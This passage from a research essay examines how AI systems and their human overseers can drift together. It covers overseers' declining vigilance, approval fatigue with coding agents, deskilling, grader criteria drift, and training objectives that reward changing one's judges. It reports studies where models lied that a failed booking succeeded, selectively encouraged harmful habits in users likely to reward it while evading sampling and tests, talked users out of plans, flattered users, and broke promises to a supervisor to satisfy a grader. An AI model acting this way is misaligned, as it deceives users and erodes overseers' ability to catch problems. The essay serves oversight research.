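People seem to be poor judges of how an AI has influenced them, so asking overseers whether they have drifted may not reveal it. In the experiment with moving dots, participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though both had influenced them equally. Most users of the biased writing tool thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had affected their thinking. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

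Teng and colleagues provide weaker evidence that people do not notice a chatbot's influence. They inferred this from participants rating the persuading chatbot and the control chatbot as about equally convincing. But someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still give the chatbot an average rating, and a sample of 53 could miss a modest difference between the two chatbots.

Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

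Explicit warnings helped in some experiments but not in others. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, warning people that the writing tool was biased made no difference, whether the warning came before or after the task. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) used a simulated medical task in three experiments to test whether people who had classified tissue images with a biased AI's help would repeat its errors without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) also used a classification task, and found that warned participants copied fewer of the AI's systematic errors. In its third experiment, warned participants still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, but were less likely to repeat its errors once they worked alone.

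Warnings can also make people resist an AI that is arguing for a well-supported view. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. All of them disagreed with the consensus among academic economists, and the model was instructed to argue for that consensus while staying truthful. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed.

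Perhaps warnings work best when people know what to discount. People can identify a wrong classification as an error, and they can tell from a party label which way the bias runs. But the writing tool offered plausible phrases, few of which a person could have rejected as mistakes. An assistant whose letters slowly become less fair is more like the writing tool than the faulty classifier, so a general reminder that "AI can make mistakes" may do little to help the team leader.

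### How long the changes last

The earlier model suggests that people will eventually object to an AI's drift if they return, even slowly, to their old standards after contact with it. Most of these experiments measured people only at the end of the task, so they provide little evidence about whether people do return. Shi and colleagues' final survey came after 28 days of conversation, at the end of regular contact, so it doesn't show whether people's preferences would have lasted once that contact stopped.

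Teng and colleagues' two-week follow-up is the best evidence here, and it suggests that the changes lasted. They describe the effects as growing stronger over time, but the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversations. They contrast their result with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days.

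Two weeks is still too short to rule out a slow return to the old standard. At the rate in the earlier model, a fiftieth of the remaining distance each month, only about 1 per cent of a shift would disappear in that time. Teng and colleagues' half-point shift towards leniency would shrink by 0.005 points, far too little to detect in 47 people. Their result is evidence against a rapid return, but it doesn't show whether people return slowly or not at all.

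### What happens in ordinary use

Several of these experiments used an AI that researchers had deliberately biased or instructed to persuade. They show how much AI can change people's judgments, which may be more than it usually does. Cheng and colleagues' live conversations were closer to ordinary use, since their sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

In the largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation counted as a risk to value judgments if the user handed moral questions over to the AI. In some of these, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic"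 or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user valued.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk to the user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

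The high ratings matter because developers may use such feedback in training. They do not show that anyone's values changed, since someone can ask for a moral verdict, enjoy it and then ignore it. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, but they also found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them and who said things like "it wasn't me".

Looking for severe cases one conversation at a time is also a poor way to find gradual drift. The team leader in the insurance example might have thousands of exchanges with the assistant, none of which would worry a reviewer. If each exchange moved the team leader's standard slightly, the total change could be large even though no single exchange counted as severe. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to detect this.

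So far, studies have followed people only for weeks. In November 2026, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues were still calling for independent long-term studies of how chatbots affect loneliness, dependence and judgment (*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*). They note that in a 981-person trial, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but acknowledge that this does not show ChatGPT was the cause, since lonely people may use it more.

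The participants in these experiments were mostly students and paid volunteers. People who supervise AI for a living have training, written rules and colleagues, which may make them harder to influence. But they also have far more contact with AI, and may lose skill or stop checking carefully even if their standards stay the same. The laboratory experiments also kept the AI's behaviour mostly fixed, so they tested only the human half of co-drift.

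Multiplying the effect of one conversation does not give the effect of years of contact. If every conversation moved a person's rating half a point in the same direction on a nine-point scale, the rating would soon reach the end of the scale. The shifts must shrink or stop at some point, and experiments lasting a few weeks cannot show how far the person's standard will have moved by then.

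## How supervising AI changes the supervisor

Most people in those experiments talked or wrote with an AI. Many overseers instead approve the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments), review what it has done, or grade its output. After a year, they may object less often than at the start. They may have become worse at spotting problems or more tolerant of them, or the AI may have improved.

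### Ability and standard

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell bad actions from good ones, and the criterion is how bad an action must look before they object. Researchers can calculate both from the share of bad actions the overseer stops and the share of good actions they stop by mistake, known as the false alarm rate.

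sensitivity = z(bad actions stopped) − z(false alarms)

criterion = −z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 10 per cent becomes about −1.3.

Suppose a claims handler approves payments that an AI agent proposes. At first the handler stops 80 per cent of the bad payments, and a year later only 50 per cent. What has happened depends on the false alarms:

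| | Bad payments stopped | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| A year later, if the standard moved | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| A year later, if ability fell | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If false alarms have dropped to 2 per cent, the handler can still tell good payments from bad about as well as before, but a payment now has to look much worse before the handler objects. If false alarms are still at 10 per cent, the handler has lost much of the ability to tell them apart. Someone who recorded only how many bad payments the handler stopped could not distinguish these cases.

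A higher criterion can be the right response to a better AI. If bad payments become rarer, a larger share of the handler's objections will be mistakes, so it makes sense to object less readily. The change in the table would be about right if the original criterion was sensible and bad payments had fallen from 50 in every 1,000 to 10. The handler would then miss 5 bad payments per 1,000 instead of 10, despite catching a smaller share of them. The higher criterion becomes a problem if the agent gets worse again. If bad payments returned to 50 per 1,000 and the handler kept the new criterion, the handler would miss 25.

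### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. A machine that does most of the work deprives its operator of practice, and leaves the operator with the rare, difficult cases that need practice most.

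Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can read them, and asks the user to approve one step after another. Users take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan describes. Many develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They then know less about the state of the work, which makes it harder to step in when something goes wrong. Over time their skills may fade, and people who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire those skills.

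The process could also reinforce itself. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired overseer might approve a vague plan because it reads well, when an alert one would reject it. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval, which is easy to measure, stops reflecting whether the action was right.

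Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. They also discuss three objections to their wider argument.

Some argue that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Others reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference in workload is real, but the evidence that people are failing to adapt is weaker. It consists largely of users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which shows people approving worse actions.

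Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that using them takes the attention and skill that overseers may be losing. They want organisations to add breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.

The kind of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to check facts in AI-written sentences with various kinds of AI assistance. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and evidence. They also became more accurate with practice, after which the evidence no longer helped them and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. So oversight can improve the overseer too, at least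 when overseers check things for themselves.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will not need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also argue that preference training can't be relied on to fix the problem, because it learns from the judgments of the same tired raters. The strength of that argument depends on how good the evidence is that the raters have got worse.

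### Approving a coding agent's commands

As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its coding agent, Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked most users for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are safe. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, but a plan can need changes without being dangerous.

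In one test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 if they wrongly refused 3 per cent of safe commands throughout, but it did not change if that rate fell from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. The testers' own files were not at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval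 with an automated check. Still, a refusal rate of 17 per cent is low even for people who are not yet tired, and the most likely explanation is that most of them did not read the command.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people gradually coming to trust the agent and moving from approving each step to stepping in when needed. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder instead stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

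The interruptions are hard to interpret. Someone who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting, so the extra interruptions may only replace refusals that no longer happen. People who keep using the tool for 750 sessions are probably those for whom it works well. Because manual approval was the default, some of them may have just learned how to change a setting they never liked. Trust may well have risen for good reason. Finding out would require comparing how many harmful actions new and experienced users let through on similar tasks.

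Trust can also outlast the reasons for it. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Such rules stay in force even if a later version of the model deserves less trust.

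### Doctors working without the AI

The best-known evidence that people lose ability after working with AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with an average of almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

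Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in the detection rate. But the detection rate is not a measure of sensitivity, because it also depends on how many patients have adenomas. The study also does not report how often doctors mistook harmless tissue for an adenoma.

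The number of examinations also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, named this extra workload as a possible cause of the drop in unaided detection. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it in the first. Since most trials find that such AI raises detection, something else, such as workload, may have lowered it in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that many trials therefore exaggerate how much the AI helps.

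*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

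| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI differed detectably from its rate before. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. Even a temporary loss would matter for AI oversight, though, because overseers usually keep working with the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything.

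### Graders whose criteria change

People who grade an AI's writing may not know exactly what they want until they see some output, whereas doctors examining a bowel know what they are looking for.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers grade a language model's attempts to pick out names from 100 tweets. Within sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and describe the resulting assessment of quality as "dependent, rather than independent".

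The added criteria probably made the developers better judges, since they now looked for real mistakes they would otherwise have missed. Relaxing the rule moved the standard towards what the AI produced. This may still have been sensible, because "all" may have been too strict for the purpose. Teachers also revise their marking schemes when they see what students get wrong. But if graders relax the rule again each time a model does worse, their grades will never show the decline.

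A grader's standard can change even when their grades look consistent. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to match their earlier grades.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, especially criteria about formatting and readability. It raises the question of whether this is a real change in standards or only a response to those particular outputs. If it is only a response, the criteria should change back when the outputs do, but a short grading session can't show whether that happens.

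A fixed list of criteria may help keep a standard steady. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, the scientists rated every idea on the same eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score. How much each quality mattered to the overall score stayed stable between the two waves of rating, which were usually a few weeks apart. Such a list fixes which qualities people judge, but they can still change how much originality they expect before they call an idea original.

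### When problems become rarer

Overseers can also become stricter. In experiments that Levari and colleagues reported in 2018, people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They also widened their idea of what counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when those became rarer. The researchers called this effect prevalence-induced concept change. If the insurance assistant stopped leaving out important clauses, the team leader might start sending letters back for a clumsy phrase.

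Chatbot Arena's voters may have done something similar. As AI in general improved, they rejected more answers from models that had not changed. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the voters had raised their standards (a change in criterion), were reading more closely and noticing more flaws (a change in sensitivity), or both. Voters who had just read answers from strong models were no harsher on their next vote, which suggests that their standard formed over a longer period.

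Rarity can also have the opposite effect. When targets are rare, as cancer is in the screening images radiologists read, people tend to miss a larger share of them. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, they usually raise fewer false alarms too, so most of the change is in their criterion. They also tend to give up searching sooner. In a single experiment, *Hip fracture or not?* found that when fractures were rare, experts became less ready to report one and novices became more ready, while the sensitivity of both groups stayed the same.

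Feedback seems to influence whether people object more or less when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier work suggesting that rare targets tend to make people object less if they learn after each decision whether they were right, and may make them object more if they don't. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 results from earlier experiments, found that feedback made the shift in criterion larger.

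These experiments mostly used simple images, so applying their results to AI oversight involves some guesswork. When people approve an agent's commands, a needless refusal holds up their work at once, but a bad approval may cause no visible trouble for months, so they will probably learn to approve more. Someone who judges whether letters are fair, by contrast, rarely finds out if they were right, and may be more likely to grow stricter as the letters improve.

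Growing stricter in this way gives little protection against an AI that slowly gets worse. A supervisor who counts more things as problems when problems become rare may count fewer again when problems become common. If more and more letters left out clauses that could help the customer, the team leader might come to object only to the most blatant omissions.

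## Why training can reward an AI for changing its judges

A claims team that has become easier to please gives its AI assistant better ratings, even if the assistant's letters stay the same. If the vendor trains the assistant on those ratings, letters that make the team easier to please can earn extra reward. The training objective then contains an influence incentive, which means it gives higher reward for changing the people who judge the assistant. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure success by people's judgments and the AI can affect those judgments.

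### A decision process in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe an AI that acts over several steps with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of situations called states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R that scores every step. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

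R(step 1) + R(step 2) + … + R(step H).

H is the horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count. For the insurance assistant, the state could be an open claim, the action a draft letter and the reward the team leader's rating. The same function R scores every step, which amounts to assuming that the team leader's standards never change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of states for the person, covering preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an action can change the person's state as well as the situation. Each human state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same letter might earn 2 points from the team leader of two years ago and 8 from today's.

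The designers therefore have to decide which version of the person should score each step. If one policy is best by every version's ratings, that policy is a natural choice. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. Bob's two versions rate these actions as follows:

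| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose training adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each moment. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 at first, while the original Bob is still the judge, and earns 100 at each later step:

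−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, doing nothing yields a total reward of 20, and influencing Bob yields 0. Over three steps, influence yields 100 and doing nothing yields 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. The best policy for any horizon above two steps is therefore always to influence Bob. The original Bob would have given the three steps of influence a total of −300.

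Even if the numbers are right, we can conclude that Bob ends up better off only if 100 points from one version of him are worth as much as 100 from the other, and Carroll and colleagues doubt anyone could establish that. They also give an example in which treating the points as equal leads a system to act against the preferences of both versions of a person. In their original state, the person gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. In their changed state, they give 25 and 20. Both versions would rather the system did nothing, but a system that maximises momentary ratings influences the person at every step except the last, because the changed person rates everything 20 points higher.

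This resembles an overseer whose criterion has shifted. If a team leader started giving all letters higher marks, training on the marks given at each moment would favour whatever kept them high, even if the team leader still preferred the old letters.

### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They differ mainly in whose ratings count:

| Objective | Ratings that count | Best policy for Bob |
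|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Influence him, if the horizon is above two steps |
| Final | Those of the person at the end | Influence him |
| Initial | Those of the person at the start | Do nothing, if he starts in his original state |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have given without the AI | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how the person develops | Do nothing |
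| Myopic | The person's now, for the current step only | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
| Privileged | Those of one version chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, none of which may prefer having no AI | Do nothing |

Using only final ratings gives an AI the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier selves' ratings don't count. Influencing Bob is rewarded even over a single step, because he rates that step after becoming a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary preference training resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered, persuaded or misled them. The comparison is loose and depends on simplifying assumptions about who gives the ratings and when.

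Scoring the system by Bob's initial standards removes its incentive to change them, but rewards it for keeping him as he was when developers first measured his preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring Bob's preferences again later may not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is.

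Serving someone's initial preferences can also change the person. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that maximises his initial ratings encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he becomes miserable. Using the ratings he would have given without the AI doesn't help, because he would still have had the ambition. It also gives up the chance for the AI to help people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone.

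The constrained objective protects both Bob and Derek by forbidding the AI to change how they develop. But in most of the examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. The privileged objective works if the designers pick the right version of the person, which is difficult.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows influence only if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as having no AI. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The AI may not influence Bob, because his two versions agree on nothing.

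Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In another example, when Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but when she is energetic, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not Bob, but a rule that uses only the ratings has to treat them alike.

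These examples are tiny and their numbers are invented. They prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does.

### Why a shorter horizon helps only partly

Influencing Bob increases the AI's reward only from the third step, so developers might try to remove the incentive by shortening the horizon, the number of steps that count. This works against some kinds of influence. An AI can't discover a ten-step strategy if its training covers only five steps, and a strategy that lowers reward at first may not have time to make up the loss. A long enough horizon can make influence the best policy. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of DR-MDPs in which the person can change only once, provided that the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run.

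A short training horizon can leave out the later harm from influencing people. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system rewarded only for the next click has an incentive to use one. A longer horizon can remove that incentive but create another, such as an incentive to build reader habits that take weeks to form.

A system's horizon may also be unclear. Suppose the assistant chooses each letter separately, but the vendor scores the letter by whether the insurer renews its contract at the end of the year. The vendor then repeatedly deploys the assistant, collects the scores and retrains it. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, this cycle produces the same policy as training over the whole period. The assistant looks short-sighted because it considers one letter at a time, but its training has effectively optimised it over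 the whole year.

### Whether trained systems act on these incentives

An influence incentive affects an AI's behaviour only if the AI learns to exploit it during training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this happens in very small learning systems. In one test, a system had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around zero, so its best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varied less afterwards, which made it easier to predict. Under ordinary training, the system did not exploit this, which was the intended behaviour.

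The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The scoring stayed the same, but systems could now learn to make the bad prediction to get easier ones later. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. The incentive to cause such a shift already existed, and the outer loop revealed it. A company that trains a model on single answers but keeps whichever version has the most satisfied users after three months may be adding a similar loop.

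Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the copies between environments so that no copy could benefit from changes it had made. This removed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in a simulated news service.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and the model learned to give it. Others asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In these cases the model exploited what users already liked or couldn't see, and did not have to change the users themselves.

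Another setting came closer to an influence incentive. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users did it much more often. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic.

Their results also suggest that overseers could easily miss such behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of the users seeking encouragement for harmful habits would reward the model for it, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while behaving properly with the rest. A random sample of its conversations would have contained mostly good advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

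Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but it led the model to change what users wanted instead. The model learned to talk them out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns did not clearly make the model more harmful, but it was too unstable to show what better long-horizon training would do. All the users were simulated and followed the same instructions throughout, so their standards could not drift from one round of training to the next. The study therefore covers only one half of co-drift, the model's adaptation to its judges.

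More recent evidence comes from the training of a commercial model, OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs during training. A model's behaviour usually looks the same either way, so the researchers created a conflict. They took versions of o3 from different points in a single training run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. Others learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished.

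Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

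During training, the grader's influence also grew on neutral matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leaders, or either group against an invented EU law. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

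The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model would follow its grader, which is different from trying to change the grader. Still, a model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes seems more likely to act on an incentive to influence its judges if it finds one.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how training on feedback from real users can contribute to sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

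The evaluations and user trial that supported the launch did not measure sycophancy specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety checks that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. The expert testers who had doubts about the new version did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

Once OpenAI saw the problem, it quickly changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This change, made late on Sunday 27 April, reduced much of the harm. OpenAI began the full rollback the next day and finished it in about 24 hours, so the flattering model was in use for less than a week.

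Warnings led to a correction in this case, but only after the launch. It helped that the change was sudden, and probably also that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so problems came to light quickly. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, which gave the company a written standard that didn't depend on how popular the new model was. OpenAI had also kept the earlier version and could restore it.

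User feedback helped get the update approved and later helped reveal the problem. Both could happen because users can like one pleasant answer without liking an assistant that agrees with everything. Clicks on single answers are a poor measure of whether they like such an assistant.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But by Carroll and colleagues' argument about horizons, a longer horizon also makes slow influence more worthwhile. A company can raise its users' satisfaction a year from now by serving them better or by lowering their expectations, and a satisfaction score alone does not distinguish between the two.

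OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. These changes give more weight to people who judge a model by the Model Spec and less to whether users like it.

### When people change as a side effect

People already like flattery, so a reward for thumbs-up clicks can explain the GPT-4o episode without an influence incentive. Flattery may still change people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people whose AI had endorsed their behaviour were surer that they were in the right than people whose AI had criticised it. If training rewards the flattery but not this change, the change is a side effect.

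We can tell the two apart by asking which letters would earn the insurance assistant the highest reward in training if the team leader's standards couldn't change. If they are the same letters as before, any effect on a real team leader is a side effect. If they are different, some of the assistant's reward came from the change in the leader's standards. Bob's system clearly got reward from the change in Bob, since its best policy would be to do nothing if he could not change.

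Carroll and colleagues use "influence incentive" more broadly, to include side effects. By their definition, an incentive exists if every best policy makes the person develop differently from how they would have without the AI. Their example is an objective that rewards only acting as randomly as possible. The objective doesn't depend on the person, but the random actions might still change them.

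Co-drift can arise purely as a side effect of training. Suppose the vendor rewards each letter solely by the rating it gets that day, and the team leader slightly prefers smooth letters. Training makes the letters a little smoother, and reading them strengthens the team leader's taste for smoothness. This change earns the assistant no reward in that round, but in the next round the vendor trains on the new ratings, which favour even smoother letters. The assistant doesn't need to plan, deceive anyone or benefit from the team leader's change of taste.

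Removing an AI's incentive to influence people would not be enough to prevent co-drift. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may also have no incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system without an incentive to preserve preferences, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. But such a system could pass every test for manipulation and still change its overseers.

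Researchers who try to remove direct incentives generally assume that accidental influence does less harm. Carroll and colleagues doubt this is true in many real settings. However, accidental influence has no built-in tendency to raise ratings, and could just as well make a team leader stricter. It leads to co-drift only if people move towards the AI's behaviour and retraining then moves the AI further in the same direction.

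## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products people see online. Companies have trained them for about two decades on the behaviour of people already using them, so they offer the longest record of a loop like the one between the insurance assistant and its team leader. The loop often changes people a great deal in simulations, but in trials on real platforms, changing people's feeds has had small or no measurable effects on their attitudes.

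### From ranking to click to retraining

A recommender estimates how much a user will like each item and ranks the items by that estimate. Users are more likely to click on items near the top. The company then retrains the system on those clicks, so each new ranking depends partly on choices that the previous ranking influenced.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with users whose tastes never changed. The users chose items partly by taste and partly by position in the list, with second place given 57 per cent of the weight of first place. A recommender trained only once made similar users' choices slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have, but the effect wore off. A recommender retrained after every round kept making their choices more alike, without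 giving users any more value.

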